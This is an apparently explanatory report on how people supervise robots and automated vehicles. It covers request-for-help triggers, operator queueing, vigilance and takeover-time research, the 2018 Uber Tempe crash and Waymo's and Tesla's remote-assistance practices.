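Each request also delays others, so unnecessary requests make useful ones more expensive. Suppose each robot in a fleet sends two requests an hour at random times, and one operator takes a minute on average to answer each. With 20 robots, the operator is busy two thirds of the time, and the average time to an answer is three minutes by a standard queueing formula. With 27 robots, it is ten minutes. If asking costs €5 plus €2 for each minute until the answer arrives, a request that avoids €15 of harm is worth making in the smaller fleet, where it costs €11, but not in the larger one, where it costs €25.

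A system can allocate operators by calculating a priority for each robot and assigning operators to the robots with the highest. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya et al., 2021) does this with the Whittle index, roughly the largest penalty for helping a robot at which helping it would still be worthwhile. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of robots, however many operators there are. *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams* (Cai et al., 2022) instead schedules an operator's help for robots that could finish alone but finish faster with help.

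Wang and colleagues show that setting each task's priority separately can produce the wrong order when the machines may also find the answers themselves. In their example, task A is urgent, but the machines have a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records. Task B is less urgent, and the chance is 10%. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. Adding a third task, C, which only the person can help with, reverses that order even though A and B are unchanged. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting, so the person should answer B while the machines search for A's answer.

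The exact solution takes too long to compute for many tasks, so Wang and colleagues calculate how much each pair of tasks delays the other and add up these costs. If neither task can proceed without the person, the extra cost of sharing is

min(w₁, w₂)/a

because the less urgent task waits an average of 1/a periods longer. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this method came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and cost 18% to 31% less than three common rules for when to ask. These figures assume that the person's answers are always correct and that the planner knows how likely each search is to succeed.

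Operators also differ in expertise, and *Learning to Schedule Deadline- and Operator-Sensitive Tasks* (2017) takes this into account when matching them to incoming requests. A robot may be out of communication range when it needs help. In *FlyKites* (2025), where robots explore an area with poor communications, the operator can help a robot only while a chain of other robots relays the signal. Asking for help then takes those other robots away from exploring.

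### What should trigger a request?

A machine rarely knows its probability of error, so designers rely on warning signs.

| Trigger | The machine asks when | It misses | It asks needlessly when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | several actions seem plausible | confident mistakes | the plausible actions are equally good |
| Novelty | the situation differs from its data | mistakes in familiar situations | the difference is harmless |
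| Predicted failure | it expects its plan to fail | dangers missing from its model | its safety margins are too cautious |
| Stakes | a mistake would be serious | mistakes whose seriousness it does not recognise | it is almost certainly right |

Ren and colleagues compared several ways of using uncertainty to trigger a request for help. Asking the language model whether it was certain gave the user no control over the success rate. Prompting it 20 times with different examples worked well at some settings but was slow. In some cases the model never chose the correct action in any of the 20 attempts, so a stricter threshold could not recover that action. KnowNo avoids some of these mistakes through calibration, but any robot that acts on a single wrong option has failed to ask for help when it should have.

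Checking for novelty can reveal problems that confidence scores miss, but sometimes late. Liang and colleagues' test for an unfamiliar crowd, for example, needs a batch of errors first. Predicted failure is the natural trigger for planners in this field, because a planner can ask a person as soon as it finds no plan within the risk limit. But the cleaning robot's planner doesn't count the risk from a toy that isn't in its model, so the robot would drive on without asking.

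Uncertainty, novelty and predicted failure help estimate how likely a mistake is, while the stakes determine how much damage it would do. The rule for asking multiplies the two. If a request costs €5 and the person is always right, a robot with a 0.1% chance of doing €100,000 of damage should ask, and one with a 20% chance of doing €10 of damage should not. A trigger based only on uncertainty would get both cases wrong. KnowNo has this weakness because it uses the same cut-off whether the bowl is for the microwave or for a salad.

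Basich and colleagues recommend tighter initial limits on autonomy where failure would be more serious, such as near pedestrians or at large junctions, and looser ones on a quiet motorway. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that planners for software agents should also account for whether an action can be reversed, whether the agent has permission and whether a person is available.

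Lowering the threshold for any trigger means the system less often fails to ask when it should, but it also makes more unnecessary requests. These can make people's answers less reliable if they start approving requests out of habit. In the road-crossing example, asking would have no benefit if frequent requests raised the person's error rate from 0.5% to 1.5%.

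## How well do people supervise automation in experiments?

The usefulness of a request for help depends on how well a person answers it, and Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes people worse at answering. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator. In a chemical plant, the operator then watches instruments for most of the shift and takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the plant is hardest to control.

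Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge warned that an expert who has only been watching may control the plant like a beginner. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency has no time for that. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, a lane-keeping system could steer against the pull of a slowly leaking tyre, and the driver might notice nothing until the system can steer no harder. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

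Small studies of industrial plants and cockpits supported this argument, though some of them favoured automation. In one study, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but an autopilot improved control in a busy cockpit simulator. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Other researchers have measured parts of the problem separately, starting with attention.

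### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention to a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Laboratory research on this began in 1948 with Mackworth, who found that people became less likely to detect brief targets the longer they watched (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*). Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026, *Advances in vigilance research*) call this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although its cause is still disputed.

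The decline typically appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a monotonous task in which detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes. Bainbridge's half-hour limit therefore seems too absolute, since people still notice most of what they noticed at the start.

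In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had participants watch the road for hazards while a simulated car drove itself for 40 minutes. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reports that participants detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. They also reacted more slowly and found the task demanding and stressful. In a follow-up study, the response to hazards fell by as much as 21% after 40 minutes, according to Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019).

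Both experiments used simulators, where nobody could get hurt and the participants knew that hazards would appear. To measure a decline within 40 minutes, the researchers also had to show far more hazards than a driver would normally meet in that time. A real supervisor may wait months for a serious failure, so a test with frequent hazards cannot show how attentive they will be when one happens.

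A lower detection rate can have two causes. The observer may find it harder to tell hazards from harmless events, or may have become more reluctant to raise the alarm. Signal detection theory separates them by also counting false alarms:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, and a higher d′ means the supervisor is better at telling hazards from harmless events. Suppose a supervisor starts by catching 90% of hazards and raising the alarm at 10% of harmless events, which gives a d′ of 2.56. An hour later the supervisor catches only 70% of hazards. If false alarms have fallen to 2%, d′ is 2.58, so the supervisor distinguishes hazards as well as before but has become more cautious about reporting them. If false alarms are still at 10%, d′ has dropped to 1.81, so the supervisor has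 become worse at recognising hazards.

A supervisor who has become too cautious about reporting hazards might improve if managers made clear that a false alarm does little harm, but one who no longer recognises hazards needs a break or a better display. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites work that attributes much of the decline in detection to caution. However, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that many common tests produce too few false alarms to calculate d′ reliably.

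### Trusting a system that usually works

Supervisors can also miss failures because they are attending to something else. After a machine has worked correctly for weeks, checking it seems less urgent than answering a message. Researchers call the resulting neglect complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency occurs mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. They also described automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow its incorrect advice.

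Mitchell and colleagues describe similar shortcuts among experienced programmers who supervise AI coding agents. The programmers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are hard to give up because they save time and usually work.

*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) summarises 103 interviews with users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Participants reported that the check for hands on the wheel was easy to get round, and some knowingly used the system in ways it was not meant for. In another study, 26 safety drivers, whose job is to supervise automated vehicles, said they had learned to brake, steer or take over early because they expected the software to make mistakes. The interviews don't measure how common either behaviour is, but they suggest that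 people supervise more actively when they see the system fail often.

Early takeovers can also make the software look better than it is. If a safety driver always brakes before a difficult junction, the company never learns what the car would have done there.

### Taking back control

After noticing a problem, the driver has to understand it, get hands and feet to the controls and act. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. They defined takeover time as the time from the car's request, or from the first sign of a critical event, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

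The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. At 110 km/h, a car travels 83 m in 2.72 seconds. The longest times came from situations without urgency, such as a request with a 60-second countdown.

To find out what makes drivers faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiment.

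| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the takeover | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Car requests a takeover, instead of giving no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
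| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer experiments. Age had no consistent effect, possibly because older drivers are more cautious and take over quickly even when they don't have to.

These averages probably make drivers look faster than they would be on the road. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part in several conditions, so many had practised. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded. Only five experiments used a real car. However, people might react faster to a real crash, because a simulated one is not frightening.

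Crashes also depend on the slowest responses rather than the average. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer, but they warn that they cannot tell from their data how much time is safe. A fast takeover may still be a poor one, because some drivers who had little time braked or steered dangerously hard.

### What a human backstop is worth

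An engineer may want to count on a supervisor when choosing the risk limit for a planner. Suppose the planner fails on 1% of drives and the supervisor catches 90% of those failures. The remaining risk is

1% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1%

On this calculation, adding a person is worth as much as a planner that fails a tenth as often. But the 90% has to include acting in time. If the supervisor recognises a share r of the failures and, having recognised one, acts in time with probability q, the remaining risk is

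p × (1 − r × q)

where p is the planner's own failure rate. The table keeps p at 1% and r at 90%. It takes 2.7 seconds as a typical mean takeover time, then adjusts it for a driver who is holding a phone or taking over for the second time. To calculate q, it assumes that individual times follow a skewed (log-normal) curve with a standard deviation of about half the mean.

| Time available | Holding a phone (mean 4.0 s) | Typical driver (2.7 s) | Second takeover (1.7 s) |
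|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.91% | 0.70% | 0.35% |
| 3 s | 0.69% | 0.39% | 0.16% |
| 5 s | 0.31% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 10 s | 0.11% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

With ten seconds of warning, the simple calculation is nearly right even for the driver with a phone. With two seconds, the typical driver removes less than a third of the risk. The table somewhat overstates the remaining risk at short warning times because people hurry when they see danger, but it also assumes that the driver's first movement immediately prevents the crash. A car that needs another two seconds to brake would have to warn the driver two seconds earlier. Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, or not building the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

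Fatigue lowers r. If detection falls by 30% over a drive, as in the first experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, a supervisor who starts with a 90% detection rate ends with 63%. The remaining risk is then 0.37%, even with unlimited time.

The calculation also goes wrong if the supervisor's 90% catch rate was measured on easier cases than those in which the planner fails. Fog, for example, makes it harder for both cameras and people to see. Suppose half of the planner's failures happen in fog, and the supervisor catches only 20% of those and 90% of the rest. The remaining risk is 0.5% × 0.8 + 0.5% × 0.1, or 0.45%. An engineer who tested the supervisor only in clear weather would have predicted 0.1%.

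A misleading scene can have the same effect. If a white lorry is hard to see against a bright sky, the software and the driver may both miss it, and the software won't warn the driver about a hazard it hasn't detected. In the worst case, a supervisor who overlooks only 10% of all hazards overlooks every one that the planner misses, and so adds no protection. In fog, a second sensor that works differently from the cameras, such as radar, may be a better safeguard than a person who sees the same scene as the cameras.

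Supervisors can also cause accidents by intervening when the planner was right. In the original example, the supervisor prevents failures on 0.9% of drives. Harmful interventions on 0.91% of the drives that the planner would have completed safely would cancel that benefit. A supervisor has to be more careful about overruling a more reliable planner, because fewer harmful interventions are enough to cancel the benefit. If the planner fails on only 0.01% of drives, the limit is about one harmful intervention in 11,000 drives.

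### When the person has the last word

Experiments on joint decisions show that people often overrule a machine that is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that each measured how well people, an AI system, and the two together performed. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision.

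Hedges' g divides the gap between two averages by the spread of the individual scores and adjusts for small samples. By this measure, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

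One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well can tell when to trust the AI. Participants who could identify birds used the AI's advice selectively, while those who were little better than chance at spotting fake reviews rejected some of its correct answers. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

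Most of these experiments used AI systems older than today's. The same researchers have since built an automated review that AI agents update as new papers appear. Its October 2026 run, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work, although a second AI system largely agreed with the first.

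These results apply only partly to a robot's supervisor. Most of the earlier experiments asked people to choose between a few answers, one case after another, and scored them on measures such as accuracy. A supervisor who slightly lowers average performance may still be worth having if they prevent fatal errors and the errors they introduce only cause delays of a few minutes. The experiments do show that engineers cannot assume a person plus a machine is safer than the machine alone. They have to test this, with the machine alone as one of the conditions.

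### Several vehicles, seen from a distance

The number of vehicles one person can supervise depends on what the person has to do. If each vehicle runs for N minutes without help and then needs I minutes of attention, one operator can serve at most

N/I + 1

vehicles. With 29 minutes between requests and one minute for each, the maximum is 30. That would leave the operator no spare time, and the queueing example in the previous section showed that waits already average ten minutes with 27. If the operator needs an extra minute to understand each new scene, the maximum falls to 15.

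An operator can divide attention among several vehicles more easily when answering their requests for help than when watching them drive. Suppose an operator looks at ten screens in turn, for two seconds each, and a hazard is visible for five seconds before a collision. The operator has only a 35% chance of looking at the right screen during those five seconds, and even then may have too little time to act. Someone who could not safely watch three vehicles drive may therefore be able to manage ten that stop and ask for help.

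A remote operator also knows less about the surroundings than a driver in the car. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, explain that a remote driver sees the road through cameras, with a delay, and depends on a stable network. If sending the video and the commands takes 0.3 seconds in total, a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 m in that time, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts.

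Remote assistance tolerates delay better than remote driving because the car still steers and brakes itself. Hans and Walter nevertheless prefer remote driving for roadworks and accident scenes. An assistant can usually help only after the car has stopped, which may hold up traffic, while a remote driver can take over before the car reaches the obstruction. Their comparison is conceptual and includes no measurements, and Hans works for Vay, which provides remote driving.

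They also describe a compromise called shared control, in which automatic emergency braking can override a remote driver's command that would cause a collision. This works like the run-time assurance described earlier. It protects against some human errors and against commands based on outdated images, but only if the vehicle's own sensors detect the obstacle.

### What improves supervision

Some of the largest measured improvements are simple. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, adding a sound or vibration to a visual signal, or replacing the visual signal with one, saved 1.41 seconds. Having taken over once before saved one second. In the backstop example, responding a second faster cuts the remaining risk with three seconds available from 0.39% to 0.16%. Keeping phones out of drivers' hands saves about as much time as a better signal. Warnings that indicate where the danger is did not make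 drivers faster, although they may help them choose the right manoeuvre.

Zhang and colleagues recommend training drivers and giving them more time, for instance with longer-range sensors, rather than inventing new kinds of warning. The benefit of practice may fade, however, because takeovers that come soon after one another in an experiment may be a year apart on the road. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the automation fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

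Dividing the work may help more than having a person check everything. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were also linked to larger gains over people working alone, unlike in the 2024 analysis. The researchers warn that neither comparison proves cause and effect, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts in advance. Their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.22, which could have been due to chance.

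Short experiments also cannot show how the job itself affects supervisors over weeks and months. In a study by Faas and colleagues, eight tutors reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students for three months. They found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. The researchers then added features to the tutors' software, including a filter for choosing conversations and a way to share them with colleagues. The filter made the work more stimulating and the tutors valued the contact with each other, but they still doubted that their corrections mattered. The study did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught.

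Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and having AI agents pause at important decisions. These proposals fit the evidence on attention, but pausing suits a software agent better than a car on a motorway, where the supervisor has to be alert before the problem appears.

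## What has happened when people supervised automated vehicles on public roads?

People supervise automated vehicles on public roads as safety drivers at the wheel, as remote assistants who advise the car, or as remote drivers who control it from an operations centre. A safety driver may have only a second or two to react to a danger the software has missed. A remote assistant usually has longer because the car can stop and wait, but the assistant can help only if the car sends a request.

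### A safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) at night on a dry, lit road. The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

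| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; classified as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round it | Looking down |
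| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; software detects an emergency but holds back the brakes | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Software disengages; speed 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the pedestrian in good time but never classified her as one. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object with no known direction even though she was walking steadily across the road. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

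Uber had also restricted the braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. After detecting an emergency, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. It gave no warning when that second began. If the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent a collision, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually rather than braking hard to soften the impact. Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever Uber's software was driving.

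The police determined that the car could brake at 0.92 g. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact and needed about 21 m to stop at that rate. Even if the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 14 mph instead of 39 mph.

The design relied on the driver instead, and the driver was streaming a television programme on a phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Earlier in the trip, when the system warned her that it was disengaging, she took control within three seconds. The alarm before the crash sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. A warning 1.2 seconds before impact would also have been too late for most drivers, judging by the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds in experiments.

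Only a driver who was already watching the road could have helped. The car was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash and needed about 22 m to stop, so a driver who noticed the pedestrian at that moment had about 2.6 seconds to start braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. Uber could have foreseen the distraction. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and on the previous lap the driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same road. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings, and it had removed the second operator from its cars. After the crash it brought back the second operator, began monitoring drivers' attention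 in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also changed the software to keep an object's history and to brake when a collision was unavoidable.

Companies still use safety drivers when they enter a new city. In October 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was testing in Philadelphia with a specialist behind the wheel, according to PhillyVoice's *After testing in Philly for more than a year* (2026). These drivers keep their hands off the steering wheel but have to be ready to grab it. Tesla appears to have supervised its robotaxis in Austin from outside the vehicle. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that they had no safety monitor on board, but Futurism cites an Electrek report that employees were watching from a car following each one.

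### Remote staff at Waymo and Tesla

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes an arrangement that most of the companies share. Aurora's driverless lorries request advice from remote staff in unusual situations, such as a road closure, and follow it only if the software finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the lorry should be able to pull off the road by itself.

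Waymo and Tesla gave these answers:

| | Waymo, February 2026 | Tesla, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff on duty | About 70 | Not disclosed |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Texas, California |
| Can they drive the car? | No, apart from an unused 2 mph tool | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Typical one-way delay | 0.15 s from the US, 0.25 s from abroad | Not disclosed |
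| How often cars need help | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Waymo's assistants respond to requests from the cars and do not watch them drive. According to Waymo's letter, a car sends a request when more context might help, even if it could go on without an answer. The next available assistant replies within seconds, but the car has usually resolved the question itself before the reply arrives. The tasks range from checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty to suggesting a path round an obstacle. A separate US team handles collisions and talks to the police.

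The 2 mph tool is for a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A member of the US team can make the car creep forward at a fixed steering angle until it is on the shoulder. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training. Moving a car a few metres at walking pace is hard to call advice, but it is also very different from driving the car through traffic.

Tesla goes further and lets staff take direct control as a last resort, according to its letter, so that a badly placed car doesn't have to wait for someone to collect it. The car has to be stationary, the software has to grant access, and the system checks the connection first. Delay is much less dangerous at low speed, since a car at 10 mph travels only 1.3 m in 0.3 seconds. Some Chinese companies, including Baidu and WeRide, also use remote driving, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

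Both services have grown since. In February Waymo had 3,000 cars and one assistant on duty for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). By about 1 December the fleet had reached 4,488, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which cites the company's recall filings. If the number of assistants on duty had stayed the same, each would now cover 64 cars. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) notes that Waymo keeps the size of its fleet in each city secret. In October Tesla began running its Austin service until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. Musk said it could not yet run later because the cars might hit pets in the dark.

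Waymo's staffing figure of 70 remote assistants for 3,000 cars rules out the idea that people are secretly driving the whole fleet, but it shows much less about how often the cars request help. Supporters of Waymo cite it as evidence that the cars need little help. The website Human Progress argues that 70 people could not cover 3,000 cars unless the software handled the vast majority of situations alone, and notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. But Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If each request took a minute to answer, 70 assistants could answer up to 4,200 an hour, or about one for every six miles driven. If each took ten seconds, they could answer about one for every mile.

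### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a vehicle equipped with an automated driving system passed a school bus that had stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up students (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

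An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The Waymo sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the same lane before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers. Nobody was hurt.

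The car had done the right thing before it requested help, but it then acted on the wrong answer it received. Waiting until the bus moved off would have delayed it by a minute or two. Waymo says that its cars can reject bad advice, and they often can. If an assistant suggests a path and a cyclist is riding into it, the car's sensors detect the cyclist and the car waits. The sensors offer much less protection against a wrong answer to a question of fact, because the car sends such questions to an assistant when its own software may not be able to settle them.

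In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Senator Edward Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated image. Neither seems likely to explain the mistake. The assistant was in Michigan, whereas Waymo's staff with foreign licences work in the Philippines, and a delay of a fraction of a second matters little because a bus keeps its stop arms out for much longer. The assistant may have misread the picture or answered too quickly. Getting a second opinion before passing a possible school bus would be an easy safeguard. If each assistant is wrong once in 100 times, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in 10,000. The benefit would be smaller if a blurred image misled both.

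The assistant's mistake was part of a longer series of violations. Austin's school district had already reported at least 19 violations since the start of the school year, and Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it had fixed the problem, but Waymo refused (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Stopping the service at those times would have protected the children without relying on the software or an assistant.

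Waymo blamed a software fault for the earlier violations, in which cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on. The January car did the same, but after a person gave it a wrong answer. Someone watching from the bus could not have told the two causes apart. The number of other cars that had sent requests for help is not public.

The NTSB has given only a preliminary account of the January case and has not yet determined a probable cause. It has since looked into another Waymo that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). In November the road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (Reuters, *US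 opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

A car may also fail to request help when it should. On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. According to AutoSpies, passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into another vehicle. The account doesn't mention a request for help, and a car is unlikely to send one when its software finds the junction clear.

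### When many cars ask at once

When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled at junctions and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, and the mayor asked the company to take them off the streets. Tandon and colleagues add that other drivers had to swerve around stationary robotaxis.

A power cut strains remote assistance because many cars need help at the same time when traffic lights go out across a city. The earlier example of one operator with 20 or 27 robots does not cover this case, because it assumed that requests arrive independently, so that when one robot needs help, the others usually don't.

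Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars normally sends 3,000 requests an hour, and each request takes an assistant one minute. This keeps 50 assistants busy, so 70 can answer promptly. If a power cut triples the number of requests, the fleet needs 150 assistants. The 70 on duty can answer only 70 requests a minute while 150 come in, so the queue at first grows by about 80 cars a minute. If each car stands still until it gets an answer, about 600 will be waiting after ten minutes. The queue levels off because waiting cars send no new requests. By then, about 1,500 cars, half the fleet, are waiting, each for about 22 minutes.

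These request rates are invented, but any company that staffs for ordinary demand faces the same problem. Keeping 150 people on duty all year would leave 100 with nothing to do on most days, and calling in 80 more could easily take longer than the ten minutes in which the streets fill up. It would be better if the cars needed less help. A car that can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign doesn't have to request help at each one, and a supervisor could settle the same question for every car in the district with a single decision. A company can also take cars off the road. Zoox wrote in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

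Some of the work also falls on people the companies don't employ. School Bus Fleet reports that a police officer responding to a mass shooting in Austin had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo, and that first responders have stepped in on at least six similar occasions. These responders acted as the human backup, but Waymo's figure of 70 does not include them.

### After a collision

The robotaxi mentioned earlier that dragged a pedestrian belonged to Cruise. The accident happened in San Francisco in 2023, after a human driver had hit the pedestrian. Tandon and colleagues class it as a failure of perception and control and note that the full story did not come out at first. They don't describe remote staff playing any part.

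A remote assistant can prevent this kind of injury only if the car stays still until they have checked the camera images. According to Waymo's letter, an alert reaches its staff about a tenth of a second after a collision, but the car is designed to pull over with or without their confirmation. A person needs several seconds to study the images, so the car may already be moving by the time they realise that somebody is under it.

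On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old who had run into the road from between stationary vehicles. The child had minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit the child and stopped almost immediately. Waymo says that braking had cut the speed to under 6 mph before the impact. No remote assistant could have reacted in time to help with the braking, and Waymo says that its assistants are not there to prevent collisions. The assistant, who was in Michigan, was useful afterwards, because nobody was in the car to call for help. The assistant called the emergency number, and the car stayed where it was until the assistant directed it to the kerb.

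### The dispute over disclosure

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff help the cars. His office concludes that they are hiding how autonomous the cars really are. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, agrees. Futurism quotes her as saying that disclosure would make it clear "how not-capable these systems really are".

The companies call the numbers trade secrets, and some also argue that publishing them would mislead people. Waymo says that the count of requests means little because its cars resolve most of them without help. May Mobility says that the figures can't be compared because each company counts differently. These objections have some merit. A car that requests help with every doubtful object may be safer than one that never does, but publishing only the count would make the second car look better. The companies could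 instead publish how often an answer changes what the car does, how often answers are wrong and how long cars wait for them. Waymo scores its assistants on correctness and speed, so it must already have some of these figures.

Motional, another of the seven, did report that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. That suggests progress with obstacles, but Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so it is unclear whether people help less often than before.

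Markey's other complaints vary in strength. His office criticises Waymo for using staff abroad, whose connection is a tenth of a second slower. That delay could matter for remote driving, but it makes little difference to an assistant who takes seconds to read and answer a question. A better objection is that foreign staff may know less about American road rules, although Waymo says it trains them on local rules. Markey's office also argues that cars depend on remote staff, since they pull over when they lose the connection, while the companies cite the same behaviour as proof that the cars are safe without help. Both can be right, because a car that can stop safely by itself may still need a person's help to finish the trip.

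### What the safety record includes

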